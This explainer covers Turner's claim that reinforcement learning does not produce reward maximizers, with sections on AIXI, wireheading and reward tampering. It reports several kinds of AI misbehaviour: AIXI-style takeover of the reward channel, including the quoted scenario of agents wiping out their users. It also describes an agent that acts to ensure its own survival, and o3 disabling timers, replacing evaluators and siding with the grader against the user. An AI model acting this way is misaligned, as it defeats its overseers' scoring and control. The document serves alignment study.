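# Reward is not the optimization target: the 2022 claim that reinforcement learning does not produce reward maximizers

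## How reinforcement learning uses reward

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by scoring what it does. The system acts, some process gives its behaviour a number (the reward), and a training program then changes the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Much writing on the dangers of advanced AI assumed that a capable system trained this way would come to want reward and might seize whatever produces the number. This assumption was strongly influenced by AIXI, a theoretical agent defined to maximize reward. In July 2022 Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher with a doctorate in the theory of reinforcement learning, argued against this assumption in *Reward is not the optimization target*. Turner argued that reward shapes a system during training, but that the system will generally end up pursuing something else.

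### The robot and the button

In one of Turner's examples, a person is training a robot to tidy a room and presses a button each time the robot puts a piece of trash in the can. Each press counts as a reward of 1, and every moment without a press counts as a reward of 0.

The robot's *policy* is the rule that turns its situation into an action. In modern systems the policy is a neural network that takes in camera images and outputs motor commands. Its parameters, a very large set of adjustable numbers, determine which commands go with which images. The *learning algorithm* is a separate procedure that changes the parameters, using a record of what the robot saw, what it did and when the button was pressed. Once training is over, the engineers can switch off the learning algorithm and take the button away, and the policy will still run.

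Ringer (2022), in *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, describes the training loop step by step because the everyday meaning of "reward" tends to obscure it. First, a robot acts through a number of *episodes*, which are single runs from a starting point to a stopping point, such as ten minutes in a messy room. A reward function then scores its actions. Gradient descent, which improves a network through many small changes to its parameters, makes the good actions more probable and the bad ones less so, and the process repeats. The policy never receives the reward. Ringer thinks reinforcement learning is closer to breeding dogs than to teaching a dog to sit by giving it biscuits, which it likes and wants more of, though people often make the second comparison. The breeder asks a hundred dogs to sit, breeds from those that do and kills the rest, and eventually gets a dog that sits on command without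 ever having given any dog a biscuit.

The breeding analogy is also imprecise. A breeder only picks survivors, whereas gradient descent gradually adjusts one network, using the record of which actions preceded which scores. Ringer's slogan describes the usual design, but an engineer could also feed the reward into the network along with the camera images. Even without that, the camera may show the robot a hand going to a button. The correction still holds for the usual design, in which the reward goes to the learning algorithm and affects the policy only by changing some of its parameters.

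### Return, exploration and value

Rewards come one at a time, and an action may pay off only much later. Learning algorithms therefore work with the *return*, the sum of the rewards from some moment onwards, usually with later rewards scaled down:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at time $t$, and $\gamma$, the discount rate, is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the reward right after the current action counts in full, and a reward three steps later counts $0.9^3$, or about 0.73, as much. With $\gamma = 0$, only the next reward counts. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when a task has no end. A reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 when $\gamma = 0.9$.

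Suppose a good tidying robot earns a press on every tenth step, indefinitely. Its return is $0.9^9/(1-0.9^{10})$, or about 0.59. A robot that seized the button and pressed it at every step would have a return of 10, about seventeen times as much. This difference is the reason for the worry about seizing reward, and both sides of the dispute can accept it. But it follows from the scoring rule alone and does not show whether training would ever lead a robot to the button, which depends partly on *exploration*.

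A learning algorithm of this kind learns from what the robot has tried. If the robot only repeats what has paid off so far, it may miss something better, so designers build in some randomness. In one common scheme the robot takes a random action a small fraction of the time and the best-looking action otherwise. A robot that has never touched the button leaves no record of what touching it does, and the learning algorithm then has no such episode to reinforce. (The network might still generalize from something else it has learned, which is one reason the matter doesn't end there.)

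A *value function* gives the return that a policy can expect from a given situation:

$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\,G_t \mid S_t = s\,\right]$$

The value of situation $s$ under policy $\pi$ is the average return that follows when the robot starts in $s$ and acts according to $\pi$. A robot holding a crushed cup over the trash can is in a high-value situation even though nobody has pressed anything yet. The name "value" can be misleading here, because a value function is a prediction of return, and a system that contains one does not necessarily value return the way a person values friendship.

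Reinforcement learning methods differ in whether the trained policy uses predicted reward to choose actions. *Policy-gradient* methods, such as REINFORCE and PPO, adjust the policy directly, making actions more probable when high reward follows them. Many of them use a value estimate only during training, to judge whether an action turned out better than expected, and the finished policy can act without it. DQN, a DeepMind program that learned to play dozens of Atari video games from screen images, instead predicted the return of each possible move and mostly chose the move with the highest prediction. That prediction is a number the network has learned to attach to screen images and moves, and the network need not represent where rewards come from, although its use of predicted return makes DQN easier to describe as pursuing reward.

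All of these methods are *model-free*, meaning that the system does not plan by predicting what its actions will do to the world, whereas a *model-based* agent does. A model-based trash robot would predict that closing its gripper here gets hold of the cup and that turning left then brings it to the can, and it would compare several such plans before moving. To compare them, it has to rank the outcomes it predicts. If it ranks them by expected button presses, a plan to grab the button will come first as soon as the robot can generate one, but the same plan will rank low if the robot ranks outcomes by how much trash is in the can.

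### Reward and utility

Economists and decision theorists instead describe an agent's goals with a *utility function*, which ranks outcomes by how good they are for the agent, normally by giving each one a number. The agent picks the action with the highest expected utility. A robot that assigns higher utility to a clean floor with the button unpressed than to a dirty floor with the button held down will tidy an empty house even when the button is unplugged. Utility describes what the robot is after, while reward is a score that enters the training process after the robot has acted.

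People confuse reward with a trained system's goal partly because researchers do use reward to specify goals. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) examines a proposal by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of the field, that any goal or purpose can be well thought of as maximizing the expected total of a numerical signal, the reward. If the proposal is right, a designer can in principle find a reward function that represents their goal, but it doesn't follow that a system trained on that function will have reward as its own goal.

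The translation has limits, too. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* mentions earlier examples of preferences that no reward function can capture if it depends only on the agent's latest experience. A small case of this kind is easy to build. Let the robot clear room A and then room B, with a blue bin and a green bin in each, and let its owner want all the trash in bins of one colour, no matter which. The reward for each deposit may depend only on the room and the colour. For blue-then-blue to beat blue-then-green, blue must earn more than green in room B. For green-then-green to beat green-then-blue, green must earn more than blue in room B. No reward function of that form does both, while a utility function over final outcomes has no trouble: 1 if the colours match, 0 if they don't. (A reward function that could look back at room A would manage it as well.)

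### What "the agent maximizes reward" can mean

Turner quotes a textbook that defines reinforcement learning as learning how to act "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". The definition does not specify whether the learning algorithm, the people who set up the training, or the resulting policy does the maximizing.

The claim that reinforcement learning maximizes reward is roughly true of the learning algorithm, by design. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes training as a search for a policy that earns the most reward. In practice, training rarely finds the best policy, but it moves the policy toward higher reward.

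The phrase can also refer to the designers' aim. They want a system that scores well because they have chosen the score to stand for something else they want. CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety: Specification in Machine Learning*, a primer from a Georgetown University research centre, distinguishes the task the designer has in mind, the proxy objective the designer writes down, and what the system does. Gaps between them are common. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind (2020) described *specification gaming*, in which behaviour meets the letter of an objective without achieving the intended outcome, as when a student copies a classmate's homework and gets the marks.

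On the remaining reading, reward is the policy's own goal. The trained robot would want reward, and would leave the trash where it was if it saw an easier way to get the button pressed. *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, treats this as a substantive hypothesis about what a given kind of training produces, and cites Turner and Ringer for the point that reinforcement learning does not guarantee it. The report still gives the hypothesis some initial plausibility, because if training keeps favouring highly rewarded actions, a goal close to reward is a natural guess. It also notes that "reward" could mean different parts of the process. One robot might want the person to be pleased, another might want the button to be pressed, and a third might want a 1 to appear in the training log. All three behave alike in an ordinary session, but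 the first has a motive to fool the person, the second to grab the button and the third to edit the log.

One of these readings can hold when another does not. Suppose the person presses the button whenever the floor looks clear, and the robot gradually learns to push trash under the rug. The learning algorithm has done its job and the return is high, but the designers don't have the clean room they wanted. The robot may have no interest in the button, only a habit of pushing things under rugs. Or suppose training fails and the robot spins in circles. Then only the designers are aiming at high return. A robot that really wants button presses is also possible, and it would still want them after the engineers had switched off the learning algorithm and there was no longer any reward to maximize.

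A text can shift from one reading to another within a few lines. Just before describing training as a search, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* says that modern training shapes an AI to act "in order to maximize" the total reward it can expect. "In order to" implies that the AI has a purpose, which the search by itself doesn't establish. The wording may just be loose, since the same discussion turns next to goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns a goal other than the one its designers intended.

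The word "agent" makes it easier to confuse the policy with the learning algorithm, because it can refer to both together. In a later essay, *Think carefully before calling RL policies "agents"*, Turner recommended not using the word for trained policies, and preferred "reinforcement" to "reward", which suggests pleasure. Turner also argued that whether reinforcement learning makes a given system more goal-directed has to be tested by experiment and can't be inferred from the algorithm's name.

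### How engineers train a language model

The trash robot learns everything from its sessions in the room. Engineers *pretrain* a modern language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, before they apply reinforcement learning. They run a large network over an enormous body of text and adjust its parameters so that it gets better at predicting the next word. This stage uses a measure of how far off each prediction was instead of a button. CSET calls next-word prediction a powerful, though far from perfect, proxy for responding sensibly to whatever a user types.

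Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining, often with a round of training on example answers in between. The pretrained network is now the policy. Its situation is the text so far, its action is the next word or fragment of a word, and an episode may be a single answer or a long task with many steps. A *grader* scores the result. It can be a person, a program (for instance one that runs tests on code the model has written) or a second neural network trained to predict how a person would rate the answer. The learning algorithm, such as PPO, then adjusts the policy much as it would adjust the robot's.

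The order matters to the dispute because it determines what a system already contains when the first reward arrives. A robot that starts from random parameters has no notion of buttons or training, so it has no thoughts about reward for an early update to strengthen. A language model has by then learned from textbooks on reinforcement learning, arguments about machines that seize their own reward, and a great deal of code for automatic tests. In the usual set-up it still never receives the reward number, but it may well work out from a prompt that its answer will be graded and guess what will score well. Turner noted in the 2022 essay that pretraining would change the starting point, in a way he had "not yet tried to analyze".

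## AIXI and the expectation that an advanced agent seizes its reward

Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist, devised AIXI as a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent. It has unlimited computing power, starts with almost no knowledge of its surroundings, and learns to do well in any environment that a computer program could simulate. Nobody can build it, because no computer can carry out the calculation that defines it. Writers on AI risk still used it, because its exact description of a perfect reward maximizer let them work out what such an agent would do.

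### The formula

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, defines the simplest version of the agent in one line. If $x_i$ stands for what AIXI perceives in cycle $i$, and the subscript $1{:}m$ for the whole sequence from cycle 1 to cycle $m$, the definition is:

$$a_k = \operatorname*{arg\,max}_{a_k}\sum_{x_k}\;\max_{a_{k+1}}\sum_{x_{k+1}}\cdots\;\max_{a_m}\sum_{x_m}\Big[\sum_{i=k}^{m} r_i\Big]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,x_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

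AIXI runs for $m$ cycles. In cycle $k$ it takes an action $a_k$, and the environment sends back a percept $x_k$ with two parts: an observation $o_k$, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward $r_k$. AIXI maximizes the quantity in square brackets, which is the sum of its rewards from the current cycle through the last. The rest of the formula estimates how large that sum will be under each course of action.

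The right-hand end of the formula accounts for AIXI's ignorance of its environment. AIXI considers every computer program $q$ that could be producing its percepts, and $U$ is a universal computer that can run any of them. The condition under the last sum keeps only the programs that output a given sequence of observations and rewards when they receive AIXI's actions as input. The sequence consists of what AIXI has already seen followed by one possible future. Each program has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits, so a program ten bits longer than another has about a thousandth of the weight. AIXI learns by dropping any program that predicts a percept that doesn't arrive. Of the programs that remain, the short ones contribute most to its forecast.

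The middle of the formula alternates between maximizing over actions and averaging over percepts. Suppose a robot has two actions left, and the trash can is equally likely to be in the closet or on the balcony. The robot can look first and then go to one of the two places, earning a reward of 1 if the can is there. If it had to fix both actions in advance, looking first would earn 0.5 on average. In the formula, the second maximization comes after the first percept, so the robot chooses where to go after seeing the can, and looking first earns 1. AIXI plans all its remaining actions this way.

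AIXI receives reward as part of its percept. Hutter's earlier introduction, *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), splits each input into a regular part and a reward part and states, "The goal of the agent should be to maximize received rewards." Hutter's reason is that humans will eventually be the agent's environment, and they want to dictate what is good and what is wrong.

Unlike a trash robot trained by a policy-gradient method, AIXI has no separate learning algorithm that could leave it with a goal other than reward. It receives reward as an input, predicts it just as it predicts the camera image, and plans for more of it from the first cycle to the last. Experience changes its forecasts but not its objective, which is the bracketed sum of rewards in its formula.

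### Why AIXI takes over its reward channel

Suppose AIXI controls the trash robot, and a wire carries the person's button presses to its reward input. With enough experience, AIXI will give most of the weight to programs that model the room, the person, the button and the wire. These programs also predict the reward for sequences of actions that the robot has never tried. One such sequence is to push the person aside and hold the button down. AIXI can find this plan by calculation, without ever having touched the button.

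The bracket contains no term for trash, so AIXI only compares two totals. Suppose cleaning earns 0.8 a step, because the person is sometimes slow to press. Seizing the channel costs 10 steps without reward and then earns 1.0 a step. With $H$ steps left, cleaning brings in $0.8H$ and seizing brings in $H-10$, so seizing wins when

$$H-10 > 0.8H \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad H > 50.$$

With 40 steps left, cleaning earns more than seizing the reward, 32 to 30. The totals are equal at 50 steps, and with 1,000 steps left seizing earns 990 to cleaning's 800. More generally, if the assigned task earns $w$ a step and a takeover takes $c$ steps, the takeover earns more when more than $c/(1-w)$ steps are left. A trainer who gives 0.99 a step raises that threshold from 50 steps to 1,000, but only a trainer who always gives the maximum removes it.

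Two changes to the example would make AIXI less likely to seize its reward. The first is to discount later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ at each step. Even over an endless future, seizing would then win only if $\gamma^{10} > 0.8$, which requires $\gamma$ to be above roughly 0.978. A robot with $\gamma = 0.9$ would keep cleaning forever. Hutter's one-line formula has no discounting, and he allows any large finite lifetime. The second change is to add a risk that a takeover fails and leaves the robot switched off. With 1,000 steps left, AIXI would then attempt a takeover only if its chance of success were above about 81%, and it would keep cleaning until it had such a chance.

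Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, made the argument more general. They imagined a "delusion box", meaning any mechanism that lets an agent rewrite its inputs before they reach it. Let $P$ be the probability, in the agent's eyes, that its environment contains such a box, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward it expects if it doesn't use one. Using the box is worth at least $P$, since the box delivers a reward of 1 if it exists. Leaving it alone is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, because Ring and Orseau generously assume that honest work earns full reward whenever there is no box. So the agent will use the box at the latest when

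$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

For $\bar r = 0.8$ this is about 0.83. Ring and Orseau mostly call their results "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems and proofs, and they assume that the agent has already explored enough to make $P$ high enough for the argument to hold. The argument therefore covers what AIXI does once it is confident that it can rewrite its reward, but not how it would become confident of this in a real building with locks.

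They also tried the box on agents with other goals. An agent whose goal was defined by its observations would use the box to show itself observations that met the goal, and an agent rewarded for correct predictions would show itself something easy to predict. Only an agent that sought knowledge of its environment had a reason to avoid constant use of the box. So the problem also affects goals other than reward, if an agent can satisfy them by changing its own inputs.

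Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, put the contrast into two formulas for a single decision:

$$V^{RL}(a)=\sum_{s,r}B(s\mid a)\,B(r\mid s)\,r \qquad\qquad V_u(a)=\sum_s B(s\mid a)\,u(s)$$

Here $B$ stands for the agent's beliefs, $s$ for the resulting state of the world and $u$ for a utility function over such states. In their example, an agent gets a reward of 1 for winning at chess and −1 for losing. A clever enough agent of the first kind will alter its sensors so that they always report a win. An agent of the second kind gains nothing by this because $r$ does not appear in its formula, so it has to reach a winning position on the board. But the second kind requires somebody to write down $u$, which is hard for a goal like making people happy, whereas giving reward only requires a person to judge how satisfied they are.

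Hutter was less certain that AIXI would tamper with its reward directly. He discussed a humanoid robot with an AIXI brain and compared hacking its reward system to taking drugs. He thought AIXI would "likely" not do it, because the robot would die and its long-term reward would be small, and he referred readers to Ring and Orseau for the opposing view. However, he also listed manipulating or threatening a teacher as ways for the robot to get more reward.

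His objection depends on whether the drugged robot neglects itself. Ring and Orseau point out that their reinforcement learner, unlike a human drug user, can replace the reward and still reason and perceive the world accurately. They then let the environment damage or rewrite the agent's code, which makes the agent mortal. In a simplified case with only two possible agent programs, the best reinforcement learner behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to survive, because once it can give itself full reward at every step, it can lose reward only by being changed into something else.

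### From AIXI to reinforcement learning in general

*Wireheading* means taking control of one's own reward signal instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The word alludes to experiments in the 1950s in which rats pressed a button to stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains through an electrode, so compulsively that they forgot to eat.

The argument about AIXI predates Ring and Orseau. An article on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk, credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the subject, with arguing that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel. The article cites a mailing-list post whose archive address points to January 2005. In a later online debate, another participant argued that trainers would punish an AI for misreading instructions long before it became dangerous, so by then it would know to ask what people meant.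 Yudkowsky answered that an AI built like AIXI would behave well while it was weak, because good behaviour gets the reward button pressed. Once the risk to themselves is low enough, he wrote, such machines "wipe out their users" and seize the buttons.

One participant in that debate accepted this about AIXI but argued that it would not apply under most realistic training methods. On this view, those methods would fix an early idea of the goal in the AI, such as doing what humans want, and the AI would then judge pressing the button by that idea and reject it. Turner later made a similar case at length in his essay.

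Other authors extended the claim from AIXI to reinforcement learning in general. Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) holds that in the real world reinforcement learning can only define "agents whose goal is to maximize expected rewards", and that this goal does not match human goals. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, which cites Dewey together with Ring and Orseau, also describes the reinforcement learners of its day as agents "whose only goal is to maximize expected reward". It accepts that such agents wirehead but does not rest its case for AI risk on them. It suggests that they might never become superintelligent, because they do not model themselves and so can't protect or improve their own hardware. Its main argument instead concerns a future AI with a utility function over states of the world.

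The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the idea to a wider audience in *Superintelligence* (2014). He supposes that an AI has the goal of maximizing its future reward. Its trainer can steer it by linking reward to good behaviour until it gains a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough power that nobody can stop it. After that, seizing the reward mechanism gets it more reward than pleasing the trainer does. Bostrom argues that the AI would still have reason to build backup systems and acquire computing hardware, rather than sit idle like an addict in a stupor, because even a small reduction in the risk of losing its reward would justify the resources.

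That passage is conditional on the AI's goal, but a later one in the book goes further. Bostrom writes that a reinforcement learner's evaluation function, such as a backgammon program's estimate of how good a position is, only improves its estimates of what is useful for getting reward and doesn't give it new final values. "Insofar as a reinforcement-learning agent can be described as having a final goal", he continues, that goal is always to maximize future reward. Because reward consists of "specially designated percepts received from the environment", he considers wireheading "a likely outcome in any reinforcement agent" whose model of the world is good enough for it to discover this way of getting reward.

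This describes AIXI exactly, including the reward that arrives as a percept and the goal that learning never changes. But the claim covers *any* reinforcement agent. Bostrom hedges on whether such an agent has a final goal, but he doesn't consider that it might have one other than reward. Turner later quoted the book's treatment of wireheading in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* as an example of the "crucial errors" in foundational texts.

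Technical work often avoided the question by defining RL agents as reward optimizers. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) ask when an agent has a reason to interfere with the process that produces its reward. In their main example, an agent earns reward by pushing diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area, and could get more by changing the program that counts them. They write in a footnote that, in their terminology, "any agent that optimizes a (cumulative) reward signal is an RL agent". Their conclusions follow for agents that fit this definition, and they propose designs that remove the incentive to tamper. They expressly leave aside the case that Turner's dispute is largely about, in which training produces a model that is itself an optimizer, with an objective that may differ from the one used in training.

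Some authors used AIXI only as an ideal. *Using theoretical models to plan for AI safety* treats work on AIXI-like agents as a kind of exploratory engineering, the study of designs that nobody can yet build. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2020 conference paper, takes AIXI's "eventual degeneration into reward hijacking" for granted and gives it as a reason to design a different agent. Turner did not object to this use of AIXI, since it involves no claim about what ordinary training produces.

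### Turner's answer, and what would make AIXI the limit

In his 2022 essay, Turner accepts everything these authors say about AIXI. He writes that it "will always kill you and then wirehead forever" unless its reward function is something like a constant. (With a constant reward, seizing the channel gains nothing.) But he considers this "not practically relevant to alignment". AIXI maximizes reward explicitly, and as far as Turner knows it is "not the limiting form of any kind of real-world intelligence" that reinforcement learning produces. He says the same of AIXI*tl*, Hutter's computable version, which limits the agent's computing time per cycle to $t$ and the length of the programs it considers to $l$ bits. Hutter puts its running time at the order of $t\cdot 2^l$, so every extra bit doubles the running time, and a limit of only 100 bits multiplies $t$ by about $10^{30}$.

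Turner gives little argument for this beyond the observation that AIXI is a reward maximizer by construction. The opposite view has some support. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes a formal measure of intelligence, due to Shane Legg and Hutter, that scores an agent by its expected total reward over all computable environments, giving simpler ones more weight. AIXI gets the highest possible score by definition, and the paper takes the approximations built so far, though impractical, as a sign that scores can keep rising with more computing power and data. If "more intelligent" means a higher score on this measure, then more intelligent agents do approach AIXI's performance. An agent with a score close to AIXI's would also have to seize its reward in the environments where doing so increases its total reward, or it would score lower in them.

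Everitt and Hutter (2018) offer a more direct reason in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*. Any intelligent agent has an incentive to reason more like an ideal Bayesian, who updates beliefs on evidence exactly as probability theory requires, so they think agents may "converge towards Bayesian reasoning as they grow more intelligent". They warn against reading too much into this for practical agents, since neural networks update their beliefs imperfectly.

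Even perfect convergence would cover only how the agent forms beliefs and makes plans. Everitt and Hutter's framework allows any utility function, and they choose a sum of rewards because they think reinforcement learners optimize that. A robot that ranks outcomes by how much trash is in the can could become an ideal Bayesian, know exactly what the button does, and still have no reason to follow a plan that leaves the trash on the floor. Better reasoning would bring it closer to the ideal for its own goal, $V_u$, without replacing that goal with $V^{RL}$.

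For AIXI to be the limit of a real training method, then, the method would also have to make the system rank its plans by predicted reward. Engineers could build the system that way. Training could also produce this result if it continued long enough in situations where seizing the channel earns more than doing the task, so that policies with any other goal scored worse and were replaced. If training never includes such situations, a policy whose goal concerns trash and one whose goal concerns the button can earn the same reward, and which of them emerges depends on how the network generalizes. The system would also need to look far enough ahead (more than 50 steps in the example) and search over plans while it runs. In a footnote, Turner guesses that the key factor is how much of an agent's computation goes into such search. He expects reward optimization from AIXI, but not from a program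 that searches ahead and uses a neural network to evaluate the positions it reaches.

*AGI will have learnt utility functions* gives a practical reason to doubt that engineers will build anything like AIXI for complicated goals. It argues that nobody can write down a function that scores every state of the world for such a goal, so any real agent will have to use a utility or reward model learned from data. The agent's goal then depends on what the model has learned, which need not be the reward channel. The goal could still be reward, because an agent that plans with a learned prediction of its own reward is much closer to AIXI than the policy-gradient systems Turner mainly had in mind.

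## What the 2022 essay claims about reward, goals and utility

Turner's title is one short sentence, but he argued for three things under it. In December 2025 he listed them separately:

- Reinforcement learning does not, by definition, produce systems whose goal is reward.
- In realistic settings, reward functions do not represent goals.
- Systems trained by reinforcement learning will not primarily pursue the reward signal.

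The 2022 essay presents only the last two as its main claims and makes the point about definitions in passing. If a laboratory trained a system that cared only about its reward, the prediction in the last line would be false, but Turner notes that the other two claims could still be true.

The claim about definitions is the easiest to defend. A paper can define an "RL agent" as one that optimizes a reward signal, as Everitt, Hutter and colleagues did, but we still have to find out whether a language model trained with PPO fits that definition.

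The essay's prediction is more hedged than its title. Turner wrote that agents will not come to value reward "intrinsically and primarily", and he expected generally intelligent ones to have "secondary, relatively weaker values around reward", so a system that values reward to some degree is not a counterexample. In September 2023 he added a note that the essay addresses model-free policy-gradient methods. He expected similar conclusions for model-based systems, though he thought the set-up would substantially affect which values emerge. The note limits the prediction more than it limits the claim about reward functions, which Turner applied to any algorithm that uses reward to compute updates.

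An earlier correction, from November 2022, changed the essay's description of how reward affects training. Turner had written that reward reinforces the computations that led to it, which suggests that training can only strengthen what a network already does. He changed this to say that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation, a process that can also build something new. After this correction, the fact that a robot doesn't yet think about reward is not enough to show that it can't learn to.

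### When an agent counts as a reward optimizer

Turner defines a *reward optimizer* as a system that gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without the task done over the task done without reward. Ordinary training seldom offers this choice, because the system usually earns reward by doing the task. Somebody would have to set up the choice for the trash robot by offering it either a button press while the trash stays on the floor or a clean floor with the button unplugged. "Reliably" is vague, though for a forecast in 2025 Turner set the threshold at more than 70% of choices across varied tasks.

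Turner gives the example of a person about to eat pizza, who can have either the pizza without the pleasure or the pleasure without the pizza. He thinks most people would take the pleasure unless they were very hungry. This choice doesn't clearly make them reward optimizers, partly because Turner doubts that pleasure is the same thing as the brain's reward signal. Enjoyment is also a large part of why people eat pizza, so someone who takes the pleasure may not have left the task undone. The choice does show that people care somewhat about how things feel, which Turner accepts, but not that they would choose pleasure in every situation. The same person might well refuse the pleasant belief that their child is safe if the child were in danger.

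*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes a small version of the choice for language models. A user asks for an odd number, but data attached to the prompt indicates that the grader rewards even ones. In a transcript the researchers selected as an illustration, a version of OpenAI's o3 model from late in its training chose the reward over the user's request, without tampering with the grader.

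AI systems that interfere with their own scoring are harder to classify. METR, which evaluates AI systems, gives several examples in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Its code found the correct answer, which the scoring program had already computed, and returned it. The code also disabled the step that the scorer needed to measure the real running time, so it seemed to finish almost instantly. In another task, o3 replaced the evaluator with one that passed every solution.

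Readers of Turner's 2025 post disagreed about a similar case, in which a model overwrote a timer so that it returned zero. One thought this was an attack on the reward itself. Another replied that a timer is an input to the reward function, like a camera, so the model had only falsified a measurement. On that view, o3 tampered with the scoring itself only when it replaced the evaluator. The choice test doesn't depend on this distinction, because in all these runs o3 took the score without doing the task. The runs don't establish that o3 does this reliably. METR found an early version of o3 cheating in 0.7% of runs across one large collection of tasks, and in every run of one task outside that collection.

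METR points out that o3 received no reward for its scores in these tests, and takes the cheating as evidence of something the model had learned in training. Anyone who applies Turner's test to a finished model has to decide whether reward includes any score that resembles the training reward, or only a number that would change the model.

An agent can also want reward purely as a means. A 2023 reply to Turner uses a thought experiment in which alien scientists train a captive human to predict alien text. After each mistake, they operate on the captive's brain to make the right answer more likely next time. A careless instructor leaves the answers in view, and the captive copies them to avoid surgery or end the training sooner. The captive doesn't care about the score for its own sake, but chooses a high score over honest prediction whenever possible, and so passes Turner's test for a reward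 optimizer. But Turner predicts that agents won't value reward *intrinsically*, so a training run could produce many reward optimizers like the captive without refuting that prediction.

While the surgery continues, the captive behaves like somebody who wants a high score for its own sake. But if the aliens offered a high score that had no effect on the surgery or the length of the training, the captive would lose interest, while the other person would still take it.

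Turner's definition also covers agents that don't represent reward. Suppose training has left the trash robot with a reflex to press any red button it sees, even when it could be tidying. The robot may qualify as a reward optimizer although nothing in its network represents reward, since Turner says explicitly that neither a representation of reward nor a search for it is necessary. Højmark and colleagues instead define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards, so the robot is not reward-seeking. A language model that does everything its user asks, but picks double quotation marks because it believes the grader rewards them, is reward-seeking to some degree. It need not be a reward optimizer, because it still does the whole task.

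Reward-seeking is a matter of degree. Højmark and colleagues measure it for a given set of situations, because a model may think about graders in coding tasks but not in conversation. Their "grader" can be the process that trained the model or a monitor that watches it after training. They count terminal and instrumental reward-seeking together.

### Wireheading, tampering and gaming

Several older terms describe what a system does to its reward and leave open why it does it. The trash robot could fall under any of them:

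| Term | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reward optimizer | The agent reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward | In test after test, the robot takes the button press and leaves the trash |
| Wireheading | The agent takes control of its own reward signal instead of doing the task | The robot holds the button down all day |
| Reward tampering | The agent interferes with the process that computes or delivers reward | The robot rewires the button, or cuts its wire |
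| Specification gaming | The agent earns reward by an unintended solution and leaves the reward process alone | The robot pushes trash under the rug |
| Reward-seeking | The agent represents the grader and acts on beliefs about what it rewards | The robot tidies only the half of the room that it believes the person can see |

The terms overlap but aren't interchangeable. A robot that cuts the wire has tampered with its reward, but it will never get any more of it. It might cut the wire because it likes tidying and doesn't want anyone to retrain it. A robot that pushes trash under the rug may know what the person is checking, or it may just have a habit that led to reward. Højmark and colleagues count specification gaming as reward-seeking only when the system does it knowingly. Their example of gaming that doesn't count is a program that played a boat-racing game by circling endlessly and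 crashing into targets for points instead of finishing the race.

The term "reward hacking" covers both reward tampering and specification gaming. Turner traces this usage to a 2016 paper and blames it for a misunderstanding. When language models began hard-coding the expected test answers instead of solving the problem, people asked him whether reward was the optimization target after all. He replied that this was specification gaming, which the 2022 essay had not been about. His reply fits hard-coded answers well, but it fits less well when a model replaces its evaluator, because that interferes with the scoring process itself.

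### Reward as a way of teaching

The claim about reward functions is the most theoretical of the three. Turner thinks most practitioners read a reward function as a statement of how good things are, such as having all the trash put away. He thinks it is better to read it as a schedule of reinforcement that builds certain habits and abilities in a network. Suppose someone claims to have found a training signal "aligned with" the goal of writing good novels. Turner asks what this predicts. It might mean that a model can score well only by writing a good novel, that this holds in some mathematical idealization, or that training on the signal will produce a model that writes good novels. Only the last is a prediction about the trained model, and whether it comes true depends on much more than the signal.

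Turner's most prominent counterexample to reading reward as a statement of preferences is *reward shaping*, which means adding extra rewards to speed up learning. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate it with a bicycle on a line of four places, with a goal beyond the fourth. Each step forward or back gives a reward of −1, and the final step to the goal gives 100. A learner that starts at the first place and wanders about will get the same reward for every step until it happens to reach the goal.

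Adding 3 for every step forward, an obvious remedy, changes the best behaviour, because a step forward and a step back now earn 1 together and the bicycle can repeat them forever. Two researchers had this problem in 1998 when they trained a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal without punishing it for riding away, and it rode in circles around its starting point.

The safer method is to give each place a number, its *potential*, and to pay the difference in potential for each move. With potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the line, and 9 at the goal, a step forward gains 3 and a step back loses 3. Without discounting, the totals are:

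| | Original reward | Bonus for forward steps | Potential-based reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step forward, then one back | −2 | 1 | −2 |
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| Nine steps, ending at the second place | −9 | 6 | −6 |
| Nine steps, ending at the fourth place | −9 | 9 | 0 |

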